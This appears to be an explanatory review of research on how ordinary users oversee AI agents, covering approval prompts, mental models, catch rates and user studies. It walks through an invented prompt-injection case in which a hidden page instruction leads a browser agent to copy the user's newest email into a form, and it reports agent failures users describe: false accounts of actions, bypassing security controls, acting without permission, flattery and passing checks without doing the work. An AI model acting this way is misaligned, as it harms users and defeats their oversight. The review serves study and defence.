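# How ordinary users understand and oversee AI agents

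## What does it mean for a user to oversee an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task in several steps by taking actions, such as clicking, editing files or sending messages. A computer-use agent operates a browser or a whole computer, using the same screens, files and commands as its user. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent chooses the steps towards a goal the user sets, so the user delegates some judgement as well as the work. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call the difference between what the user requests and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can misread the goal, understand the goal but plan badly, or carry out a good plan badly. Overseeing an agent means noticing these failures and correcting them.

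### From instruction to tickets

Suppose a parent wants an AI agent to get four tickets to a local museum for Saturday. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of museum tickets to show where a user can step in. The big consumer products now offer much the same controls, though they differ in important ways.

A user can set limits before giving an agent a task. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers an agent that runs its browser on a remote computer. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before opening each new website. Under "auto approve", it checks the address itself and pauses only if the address seems unsafe. "Always allow" lets it open any site, and OpenAI advises against this setting. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a similar choice for actions. The user can approve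 them by hand, leave them to an automatic safety check, or skip approvals altogether.

The user next checks the agent's plan. In Google's Chrome browser, the user reads the plan and clicks "Start Task" if it is correct (Google, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*). Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, also lets the user rewrite the steps. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025, *Magentic-UI*) chose plain-language steps over a program, giving up some flexibility so that people could read and edit them. They argue that a misunderstanding is much easier to fix at this point than after a run of several minutes or hours. The parent, for example, might replace a ticket reseller with the museum's own site. But a plan contains only what the agent has found out so far, so it will look just as sensible if the museum is closed on Saturday.

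Once the agent starts, she can watch it. Magentic-UI shows the live browser next to a trace, which is the record of plans, actions, reasons and screenshots that an agent gives its user. She can also do something else in the meantime. OpenAI's agent keeps working after the user closes the computer, and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

The products handle checkout differently. OpenAI designed its agent to send an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action, before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. Google's agent may ask the user to take over and complete the transaction. Anthropic bars its Chrome agent from making purchases in any permission mode. The parent's last chance to check before she pays may therefore be a question in a chat window or the checkout page itself. She can also take over earlier. In Chrome, she can click "Take over task",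 pick the date herself and hand the task back.

When the agent reports that it has finished, she can check the result against the trace or ask follow-up questions. Google warns that its agent may say a task is done when it isn't. Whether she can undo what the agent did depends mostly on the action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible steps where the task permits, such as saving drafts, doing dry runs, and moving files to a recycle bin instead of permanently deleting them. She can remove a ticket from a shopping cart, but once she has paid for it, she can undo the purchase only if the museum gives refunds.

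### Mental models and folk theories

How closely the parent looks at any of this depends on what she expects the agent to do. People predict what a system will do using a mental model, which is their internal picture of how it works. The picture doesn't have to describe the machinery correctly. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can understand without knowing any thermodynamics. Donald Norman made the same point in a 1983 chapter of *Mental Models*, where he wrote that a model must be functional but usually isn't accurate. He also observed that people's models are incomplete and unstable, and that people have little ability to "run" them, or work out in their heads what the system would do next.

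Researchers can score a mental model by testing the predictions people make with it. Popowski and colleagues showed 1,250 participants a social media feed ranked by an undisclosed algorithm, then asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. For an agent, an equivalent question might be "Will it ask before it pays?"

A folk theory is a looser, informal explanation that lay people share, and it can include the motives of the system's makers. "It chose the reseller because the company gets a commission" is an example. Popowski and colleagues note that researchers who collect folk theories care less about whether they are correct than about what they reveal about users' perceptions. A wrong theory can still be useful. A parent who suspects a commission may check the seller more carefully, which protects her even if there is no commission.

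### User and overseer in one person

In a hospital or a control room, overseeing a system is somebody's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate, meaning that an organisation designates people for the role and trains them. Its example is a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses that other clinicians reach with an AI tool. People in such roles are typically experts in the subject or specialists in detecting AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act likewise requires deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out.

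Nobody appoints or trains the parent to oversee the agent. She gave it the instruction and wants the tickets, and she also checks its work. Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can hold at the same time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents that ask their users for approval make this double role normal, and that it is a hard one. The parent wants the job finished quickly, but as its overseer she ought to slow it down. Passi and Singh observe that reviewing every action defeats much of the purpose of using an agent. Yet Google describes monitoring by the user as "the most important way to protect against risk" with its agent.

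### What a catch requires

The parent can catch an error only if the evidence is visible, she recognises it, and she can act in time. These conditions condense a framework by Gaube and colleagues, which covers both monitoring and intervention. The overseer can monitor an agent if the right information is available and she detects it and interprets it correctly, and she can intervene if she is able to act and a workable action exists.

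Evidence can be missing from everything the user sees. If the museum's closing notice is on a page that the agent never opened, no trace will contain it. Sometimes the evidence is in the trace but not in the result. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that tested agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to average the movement of a group of fruit flies, and the agent used one fly's movement for the whole group. By luck that fly was close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's check, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they read through the agent's steps.

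Users can fail to recognize an agent's mistake for two reasons. First, there may be too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Second, users may lack the knowledge to interpret the evidence. The lead researcher in the same laboratory worried about mistakes between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Such a mistake shifts every label by one video frame, but the code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. The parent faces a milder version of this problem, since "Selected 14 June" is evidence of a mistake only to someone who remembers that Saturday is the 13th.

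A stop button is of little use after the agent has paid, or if the user can't tell in time that she should press it. Passi and Singh complain that builders concentrate on ways to intervene and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

Losses compound across the stages. Suppose evidence is visible for 80 of 100 errors, the user recognises 70% of those, and she acts in time on 90% of the ones she recognises. She catches about 50 of the 100 errors, even though no single stage loses more than 30% of the errors that reach it.

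### Catch rates and false alarms

The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer stops or identifies. A false alarm is a harmless action that the reviewer stops. In the table, which uses invented numbers, each reviewer sees 200 approval prompts, 10 for dangerous actions and 190 for harmless ones.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped (catch rate) | Harmless actions stopped (false alarm rate) | Share of stops that were right | Sensitivity (d′) |
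| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 8 of 10 (80%) | 19 of 190 (10%) | 30% | 2.12 |
| Ana, after an alarming warning | 9 of 10 (90%) | 38 of 190 (20%) | 19% | 2.12 |
| Ben, who refuses nearly everything | 9 of 10 (90%) | 171 of 190 (90%) | 5% | 0 |

Ben can't tell a dangerous action from a harmless one. Only 5% of his refusals are right, which is what he would get by refusing prompts at random. Catch rate alone doesn't show this, because his equals Ana's after the warning and is higher than hers before it.

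The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to raise the alarm. Sensitivity is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The criterion, c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)], measures readiness to refuse and is lower for more suspicious reviewers. The warning moves Ana's criterion from 0.22 to −0.22 but leaves her sensitivity unchanged, so she catches more because she refuses more often. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which the overseers are language models, argues that one accuracy score cannot distinguish sharper detection from greater suspicion, which call for opposite design changes.

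So if a study reports only how many dangerous actions people stopped, we can't tell whether they understood those actions. If the researchers recorded only clicks on "refuse", someone who turned down a fraudulent ticket site because the tickets were too expensive is counted as having spotted the fraud.

### What research on automation had already found

Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system does or advises without looking for contrary evidence, was a known problem long before AI agents. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) reviews the evidence and reports that people who rely too heavily on automated outputs fail to detect errors in them. Training overseers and showing them confidence scores each help in some studies, but not consistently.

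Habituation means that people pay less attention to a prompt, such as "Allow this action?", the more often they see it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, two companies that build agents, both identify habituation as a core vulnerability because users come to approve actions without scrutiny.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to supervise the work it takes over, while making them less fit to do so. She was writing about process plants and flight decks. Operators who only monitor lose the skills they need to take over and their feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making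 operators keep a log doesn't solve this, she noted, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same decline now affects people who oversee AI agents. Their argument fits the parent's attention better than her skill, because she'll still know how to buy a museum ticket next year. Someone who has an agent do their bookkeeping may lose the skill as well, like Bainbridge's operators.

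### Whose oversight the studies measure

Much of the evidence on agents comes from people who build software or work for technology companies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied software developers and describes this as a start on evidence from "at least one specific domain". *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) followed 19 developers at a company that was actively promoting AI products. Most were new to such agents, and the researchers had told them to try AI on every task. Studies of computer-use agents have the same limitation. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited the 12 participants in their first study from a large technology firm, and *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) recruited within a single technology company for all its studies.

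Online recruitment widens the pool of participants, but they can still be more technical and educated than ordinary users. Of the 303 participants in *Are You Sure?* (2026), 39.3% were IT or technical professionals and 89.1% had at least a bachelor's degree. The 31 participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) were closer to ordinary users. None had used an agent of this kind before, though most of them used chatbots and similar tools often.

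Some of what holds for developers may not hold for ordinary users. A developer can read the code that an agent changes, run tests on it and restore an earlier version, but someone whose agent has sent an email can do nothing comparable. Developers' habits may not transfer either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed said they review an agent's changes step by step, but this is weak evidence of what people who can't read the changes would do. Everyday tasks are often simpler, however, and the parent knows better than anyone which day she wanted to go. Ordinary users won't necessarily do worse than developers at everything, but it's hard to see how they would do better on work that they could not have done themselves.

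## What do users believe agents are and can do?

People who use an agent already have some idea of what it is, probably drawn from search engines, chatbots and films. Researchers have asked people what kind of thing they think an agent is, what it can access, what it remembers or leaves behind, and how it makes decisions. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and observed sessions, with 15 to 31 people in each study. The larger studies concern AI in general, or analyse what people chose to write about their agents online.

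### What kind of thing it is

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and explain their answer. They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, matched the samples to the US population, and collected 11,790 usable metaphors. Software grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand until 20 remained.

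No single metaphor dominated. People compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10% of answers), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%) or an assistant (8%). Fewer compared it to a child (4%), a teacher (3%) or a friend (2%). Only 57 people (0.5%) compared it to a thief, typically because it copies other people's writing and art. Over the period, comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became rarer. Human-like metaphors increased by 34%, based on a language model's estimates of whether "he" or "she" fitted each metaphor better than "it".

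The metaphors people chose were correlated with their trust in AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and the use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust, which rose to 21% when the metaphors were added along with scores for how human-like, warm and competent they made AI sound. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. But people may choose "thief" because they already distrust AI, so we can't tell from these figures whether the metaphor came first. The participants were also describing AI in general, and few of them could have used an agent at the time. In 2023, "an assistant" probably meant something that drafts an email and leaves the user to send it.

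*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 US adults that tested whether beliefs about an AI cause reactions to it, by varying what participants were told. Three pilot studies first explored what lay people mean by autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) and sentience (the capacity to sense and feel). In the experiments, participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and looks things up. In the autonomous version, Corion switches itself on when a breeze cools the room and decides to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, it feels intense pleasure at the breeze. Comparison groups read that Corion lacked the quality being tested. Everyone then rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general.

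The table gives the results of the first two experiments as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The last column describes the third and fourth experiments, which varied autonomy and sentience together.

| Reaction | Autonomy description | Sentience description | Experiments that varied both |
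| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing a mind in Corion | 1.47 | 2.14 | Both raised it, sentience far more |
| Crediting Corion with the quality left out of the description | 1.30 (sentience) | 1.64 (autonomy) | Both effects remained but were much smaller |
| Thinking people should treat AIs well | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) | Both raised it |
| Thinking AI may be harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 | Only autonomy raised it |
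| Supporting bans on advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 | Autonomy had no effect; sentience lowered support in one experiment and had no effect in the other |

Averaged over all the outcomes, sentience had a larger effect than autonomy (0.90 against 0.70). Autonomy was the belief that consistently made AI seem threatening, but the effect was small. It shifted answers by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and accounted for 0.3% of the variation in the fourth, which was the largest. The second row of the table may matter more for agents. People who were told that Corion had feelings assumed that it also made its own decisions. A user might make the same assumption about an agent that merely chats warmly. However, the experiments measured opinions about a fictional machine, so they don't show whether users who feel more threatened also watch an agent more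 closely.

People who have tried something closer to an agent mostly describe it in terms of search. In *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, Brachman and colleagues gave 24 people four information-seeking tasks with Gent, a chatbot that breaks a question into actions, gives a reason for each and cites its sources. The participants worked for a large international technology company, according to a summary of the study, *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025). Even so, 17 of them talked about search and only nine mentioned language models or similar concepts. They described the websites Gent consulted but often left out the model and the software around it, which determine what Gent does next.

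Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, asked 20 students at King's College London to think aloud while using Copilot, the AI built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. These students, too, most often described the AI as something that runs a web search and summarises the results. That is close to the truth, since Copilot bases its answers on a Bing search. But this belief becomes a problem when the same kind of sidebar can also take actions. A search engine can return a bad page without changing anything, so people who think of an agent as a search engine have little reason to ask what it might change.

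### What it can reach

The question of what an agent can access is most pressing for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Users extend it with add-ons called skills, many written by strangers. For *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 20 to 38, ranging from non-technical users to developers who had deployed such agents. Some had used OpenClaw or something similar, while others had only considered it or heard about it. The interviewers asked what might happen if participants installed a stranger's skill, or if they let an agent run a programming project on their computer.

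Twelve of the 16 participants called such systems risky but had no concrete idea of what a skill could do. One didn't know whether to imagine "an extension, a script, or just a smarter prompt", and said these felt like very different levels of danger. The dangers do differ, because a script can delete files by itself, while a bad prompt does harm only through what the agent then does.

Participants also overlooked some of what the agent could access. They thought of documents and API keys (the passwords that programs use with each other), but not of passwords saved in a browser, system settings or background programs. Many first described the agent as an advanced chatbot, then changed their minds when the interviewer mentioned specific actions. Participants were therefore learning about the agent during the interviews meant to record their beliefs, and ordinary users get no such prompting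 before installing one.

Without a clear idea of the danger, participants trusted skills that looked popular, tutorials that looked professional, and friends who knew about computers. One planned to stay safe by asking somebody technical for help. Fourteen of the 16 had started using these agents because of urgency, pressure or social influence, often a fear of falling behind at work. Few had begun by asking whether the agent was safe.

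Some OpenClaw users keep giving the agent more access. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Wan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to April 2026. A language model selected the posts and coded what each writer cared about, which part of the agent was involved and whether the writer got what they wanted. Writers who cared about what the agent let them do got what they wanted 77.3% of the time, compared with 44.4% for those who cared about what the agent could access and who controlled that access. The researchers also read a sample of excerpts closely and noticed that people who valued the agent's independence tended to widen its access, including one person who was getting it a phone number and a debit card.

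The human coders who checked the model's work on 400 posts could see its labels, which probably raised their agreement with it. These numbers are also based on posts rather than people, and one enthusiast may have written dozens. The observation about widening access rests on 40 excerpts, which are enough to show that some users do this but not how many.

Users of web agents are also unsure what their agents collect. For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China, all with university degrees and 14 of them men. All were familiar with at least one agent, such as Operator or Manus, and a few may have known more than most, since the agents they knew included some that participants had developed themselves. Many still had no clear idea what data their agents collected or passed on. They worried most that screenshots might capture account details and then be used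 for something else. Some supposed, without evidence, that the companies trained models on their data or stored it on remote servers.

Some participants also thought that an agent could collect company files stored on their laptops. Zhang and colleagues count this as a mistake, but whether it is one depends on the product. An agent confined to a browser on a remote computer can't open files on the user's laptop, but one of these participants had used an agent to rename their files, which requires access to them. People who switch between products can therefore hold a belief that is true of one product and false of another.

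Add-ons complicate matters further because they bring in other companies. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people went through the steps of booking a hotel, once in ChatGPT with an Expedia add-on and once in Google's Gemini with Google's own hotel search. They then drew where they thought their information had gone. Their drawings for ChatGPT were simpler and more alike, and they trusted ChatGPT with the Expedia add-on more, although people usually trust a company's own services more than a third party's.

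Wang and colleagues attribute the higher trust to the simpler picture. That is plausible, but people may also have been wary of Google because they already knew how much data it holds. Participants also entered invented personal details from a sheet, so they risked little of their own information.

### What it remembers and leaves behind

Several of Peng and Li's participants doubted that they could remove an agent completely. One said that after uninstalling it, they wouldn't know "whether it is really gone". The less technical participants felt this most strongly, while those who knew more could name possible leftovers, such as extra software packages, altered settings or a forgotten file of passwords. Their doubts were reasonable, because agents of this kind can keep transcripts and memory files and may install other software to complete a task, so deleting the main program does not return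 the computer to its earlier state. Participants wanted a record of what had changed and what they should undo, which Peng and Li tried to provide with a prototype called AgentTrace.

People can also be wrong about what an agent does between tasks. One Reddit user in the study by Ma and colleagues discovered that OpenClaw had been waking up 48 times a day to check whether anything was scheduled, and charging each check at an expensive model's rate. Such surprises were common enough that metering and billing had the lowest satisfaction of the 18 aspects the researchers coded, at 35.3%. Users can learn from a bill that an idle agent is still doing things, but a bill won't show them that an agent has left a password in a log file.

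Seymour and colleagues found that students using Copilot worried little about what it might learn about them. They complained that it didn't know them well enough, unlike TikTok, which had inferred their tastes without their having to describe them. To make up for this, they typed in more about themselves. One student didn't realise that a request for halal restaurants revealed something about her religion until an interviewer raised privacy. None of the 20 students asked Copilot during the sessions what would happen to their data.

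Many of the students also believed that Copilot would give the same answer to the same question in future, as long as its sources hadn't changed. But language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the answer can change even if the sources don't. This mistaken belief could lead someone to stop watching an agent because it bought the right tickets last month. OpenClaw users on Reddit, however, described the same setup working on one occasion and failing on another.

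### How it decides

When asked how Copilot chose what to include in an answer, the students agreed that it chose by popularity, but they had different ideas of what that meant. Some thought it took the top results from a search engine, and others thought it took the pages with the most clicks. One thought it repeated whatever most sources said, and another believed it learned from other users' feedback on earlier answers.

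Some explanations of Copilot involved its makers' motives, as folk theories often do. Students suspected that companies might pay to have their links appear, and disliked the idea. They also assumed that Copilot favoured Microsoft's own pages, but saw this as normal business.

Gent's users could see much more of how the chatbot worked, because it displayed its actions and its reason for each. They judged its answers by the descriptions of its actions, but also by what they already knew and by the style or length of the response. They were often confident in wrong answers. Sixteen of the 24 users wanted more information about the chatbot's logic, but five of those 16 never opened the details already available.

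The most important belief for oversight about an agent's decisions is probably about when it will stop and ask the user. Some of Peng and Li's participants assumed that the agent would check with them before each meaningful action, and realised only during the interview that it might carry out many steps after a single instruction. Their assumption is true of some products under some settings, but not when the user, or the friend who set up the agent for her, has switched on auto-approve.

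People may also expect an agent to ask about their preferences when it won't. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, one participant planning a holiday complained that the agent hadn't asked whether he wanted one bed or two, or a view of the pool. The agent had made these choices itself. A user who assumes the agent will ask about anything she left undecided won't check for choices like these.

### "It sees only the tab I opened"

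Suppose the parent uses an agent that works inside her own browser, where she is signed in to her email. She opens the museum's ticket page and starts the agent. She believes that it sees only that tab, and that it sees the page as she does.

She is wrong on both counts. Many web agents read the code behind a page, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the code can contain information the page doesn't display. An agent that can open pages in her browser can also open her mailbox without a password, because she is already signed in.

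Now suppose an attacker has hidden an instruction in the page's code for any AI agent to copy the visitor's newest email into the booking form's "comments" box. This is a prompt injection, text that an agent mistakes for instructions from its user. Supervision then fails in four steps.

1. Before the task starts, the parent stays signed in to her email and lets the agent act without asking. As far as she knows, the worst it can do is buy the wrong tickets.
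2. While the agent works, she watches the museum tab. The agent opens her mailbox in another tab, where she has no reason to look.
3. If she has left approvals on, a prompt asks whether the agent may open her email. She decides that it must be looking for the booking confirmation, and allows it.
4. When the agent finishes, she checks the tickets. There are four of them, for Saturday, at the right price, so she is satisfied.

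She had evidence in the second tab and again in the approval prompt, early enough to stop the agent, but she had no reason to find either suspicious. A rough belief such as "it can open anything I'm signed in to" would have led her to sign out of her email first, or at least to wonder why buying a ticket required reading it. She didn't need to understand the page's code, and neither closer attention to the museum tab nor another reminder to be careful would have helped.

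The example is invented, and the same belief does less harm with a different product. OpenAI's cloud agent uses a remote browser and can't reach the tabs on the parent's laptop, so her belief would be nearly right until she signed in to her email in that browser. Overestimating an agent's access tends to cause inconvenience. If she thought the agent could read every file on her laptop, she might refuse to use it for a safe task.

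### Beliefs that change what people do

Researchers know much of what people believe about skills, uninstalling and stored data only from interviews. Peng and Li did not watch their participants vet a skill or clean up a computer after removing an agent. Someone who can't define a skill might still refuse to install one. Researchers have watched people act on a few other beliefs.

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* provides the best observations. The researchers reviewed the marketing of 102 products sold as agents and found three advertised uses: operating other software, producing documents and giving advice. The corresponding tasks in their study were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. Each of the 31 novices did two of these tasks with Operator, an OpenAI agent since folded into ChatGPT, or with its competitor Manus,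 and talked through what they were doing.

Some participants thought they had to give an agent one step at a time, so they typed only the first step. The agent treated that step as the whole task, and they felt trapped. Others underestimated what the agent could do. One expected to supply the material for her slides and was surprised when the agent did the research itself.

A button labelled "Take Over" caused a more serious misunderstanding. Operator asked participants to take control of its browser and sign in to Google Slides, after which it would continue. At least one participant thought she was supposed to make the slides herself, and objected that "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". She thought the agent was giving up, but taking over is one of the main ways a user can correct an agent.

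Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without showing an error message, and many participants didn't realise that anything had failed. They blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves. This affects supervision, because people who think the fault is their own have no reason to stop the agent. Another participant noticed how many progress reports the agent produced and wondered whether hiding them would make it run faster. Hiding them would have removed the record he needed to check its work.

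The students using Copilot also acted on their beliefs. Those who thought that details got lost in long prompts wrote several short ones, and those who thought Copilot responded like a person wrote to it as they would to one. When an answer disappointed them, they often blamed their own wording. Their most clearly harmful belief was that a citation makes a claim reliable. They usually saw that a link was there and didn't open it. One student had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, and the interviewer got her to look at a cited website. The site offered training in how to talk to people in distress and had "thyme" in its name. She was confused, but still thought the answer sounded logical.

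Students who checked an answer often used a search engine, even though they believed Copilot had taken its answer from one. If a mistake had come from the search results, the students would have found it again and taken it as confirmation.

Researchers in both studies saw a belief and a matching action in the same person, but they didn't change the belief to see whether the action changed too. A confident person might trust citations and also dislike checking, without one causing the other. Somewhat stronger evidence comes from *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction with an Adaptive Dialog Agent* (2025), a study of a system that helps people find information through conversation. Users held conflicting ideas about how the system worked, and the accuracy of those ideas affected whether they got what they wanted. The researchers asked about these ideas before and after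 each person used the system, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction with an Adaptive Dialog Agent* (2024).

They also tried adapting the system to its users' beliefs, and found that conversations became more efficient and succeeded more often. This suggests that developers could design agents around what users expect, without having to teach users anything. For example, if people expect an agent to ask before it opens their email, developers can build it to ask. But a design that helps users get the right information may not help them stop a dangerous action in time. To test how users' beliefs affect oversight, researchers could tell half the users what an agent can reach, leave the other half with their own guesses, and count how many harmful actions each half stops.

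## Do users learn to supervise agents by using them?

Using an agent corrects a false belief only if the user sees something go wrong and correctly identifies the cause. A parent who thinks an agent sees only the museum's browser tab will keep thinking so if it opens her mailbox without her noticing and still buys the right tickets. Each such success also makes her a little more confident.

A user sees a biased sample of what an agent does. Suppose it makes a mistake in 10 of 100 tasks. Six of the mistakes show up in the result, such as tickets for the wrong day. The other four don't, such as a booking fee she could have avoided or a copy of her email in a stranger's form. She will remember the agent going wrong 6% of the time. She will learn to check dates because she has seen the agent get them wrong, but using it won't teach her to check for the mistakes she didn't see.

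### After a failure that people notice

Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, describe what people do once they notice a failure. They interviewed 36 graduate students at a US university between May and September 2025. All but one used language models, mostly ChatGPT. The students went through a repeating cycle in which they noticed a failure, recognized a risk, found a way to reduce it, and then found a reason to accept the remaining risk, such as the time they saved.

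One doctoral student relied on ChatGPT for statistical programming until a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. The student discovered that ChatGPT had written a function that simply produced the expected-looking output, and had accepted it without noticing. The student now tries documentation and ordinary searches first and uses ChatGPT only as a last resort. If the graph had changed slightly with each new dataset, the student might still not know it was made up.

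The same student had forgotten how to set up a basic data table because ChatGPT had always done it. Using the tool had made the student lose some of the knowledge needed to check its work, much as Bainbridge described happening to operators in process plants.

Of the 36 students, 31 checked answers against something other than a language model, 25 described losing trust, and 22 had stopped using a model for particular tasks. One stopped using it to find research papers after it kept inventing them. Viana and colleagues relied on the students' own accounts and didn't observe how often or how well anyone checked. The students were also describing chatbots, whose answers at least appear on the screen. The extra care people take after a visible failure can be short-lived.

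### What users report going wrong

Agents can fail in ways that a chatbot can't. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) catalogued the failures that users describe, using 163,487 posts by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities from January 2025 to June 2026. They counted failures in how an agent handled the work its user had entrusted to it, such as exceeding the request or claiming to have done something it hadn't, but didn't count being unable to solve a programming problem.

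The researchers used samples of the posts to build a list of 23 failure types in seven groups, and named the list MANDATE after the groups' names. A language model then searched the whole collection and found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts.

| Group (number of types) | What the agent does | Share of reported failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Termination and resources (3) | Runs on without progress, costs too much or stops too early | 29.0% |
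| Adherence (4) | Ignores an instruction or departs from the agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation (4) | Gives a false account of its actions, tools, surroundings or sources | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries (6) | Does unrequested work, acts without asking or bypasses a security control | 15.7% |
| Social norms (4) | Sounds too certain, flatters the user or gives way too easily | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information (1) | Reveals private data | 2.5% |
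| Deceptive optimisation (1) | Passes a check without achieving what the user wanted | 1.9% |

The shares cover only failures that people noticed and bothered to post about, so they don't measure how common each failure is. Most of the posts came from communities for programmers or for people who run models on their own computers. In a test on 95 posts, the language model rarely reported a failure that human readers rejected, but it missed about a third of the failures they found.

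Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of complaints, while termination and resource failures grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions and that people responded by giving them longer jobs. Someone who learned in early 2025 to watch for ignored instructions would therefore have needed to learn to watch for other failures by 2026.

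### What they remember, and what they expect to notice

The same researchers surveyed 73 experienced agent users in July and August 2026, 45% of them software engineers and 32% researchers. Each participant first described from memory a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations on a delegated task. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific event that fitted the definition, and their stories covered 14 of the 23 types. Each participant then read descriptions and short scenarios for five types and said whether they had experienced them. Between 14 and 17 people judged each type, and at least one of them had experienced it.

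How often people recalled a type had almost no relation to how often they recognised it (Spearman's rho was −0.06, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones). For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

The survey's method may explain some of the mismatch. It asked for a single story, so people presumably chose a memorable one. A ranking based on about 15 people per type is also unstable, and reading a scenario can persuade people that something similar happened to them. Even so, half of these heavy users did not give one concrete example of the kind of failure they might be watching for.

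Participants also rated each type of failure from 1 to 5 for how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to expect the more serious types to be harder to notice (rho = −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control the most serious, at 4.24. They expected this to be hard to notice, along with other serious failures such as acting without permission and falsely reporting what the agent had done.

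However, the survey participants only read about a failure and judged how easy it would be to notice. To test whether people notice failures, researchers would have to hide some in real sessions and count how many people found them. The ratings of seriousness and ease of noticing may also have influenced each other, since a failure can seem more serious because it sounds hidden.

People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who found it plausible but hadn't experienced it. They also thought it less serious and were more willing to delegate again. Experience may have taught them to spot the failure, but people can only report failures they noticed, so the "experienced" group leaves out anyone who missed one. Five of 17 people had seen an agent bypass a security control, and one of 14 had seen an agent expose private information. These failures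 may be rare, or most of them may go unnoticed.

Participants who had experienced a failure most often changed their instructions to the agent (36% of their longer-term remedies). When an agent had overstepped its authority, people tended to restrict its permissions, and when it had misreported its work, they tended to check by hand. One participant now reads every changed line before accepting it instead of trusting the agent's summary, so the next false summary will be easier to catch. A new instruction may help less, because ignoring explicit instructions was the second most common type of agent failure on Reddit (13.0%).

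### What makes an agent predictable

Even if the parent could see everything an agent did, she would still have to find the pattern in it. Popowski and colleagues ran an experiment on when people can find such patterns, using 25 algorithms that rank social media feeds, from simple counts to large language models. Each participant practised predicting one algorithm's rankings and was told after each guess whether it was right, then took a final test without feedback.

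The researchers proposed that people can predict an algorithm only if it meets three conditions:

- It is *available* if the thing it responds to comes readily to mind.
- It is *compact* if people can grasp its behaviour as a single idea.
- It is *aligned* if it applies that idea in the same way as the person would.

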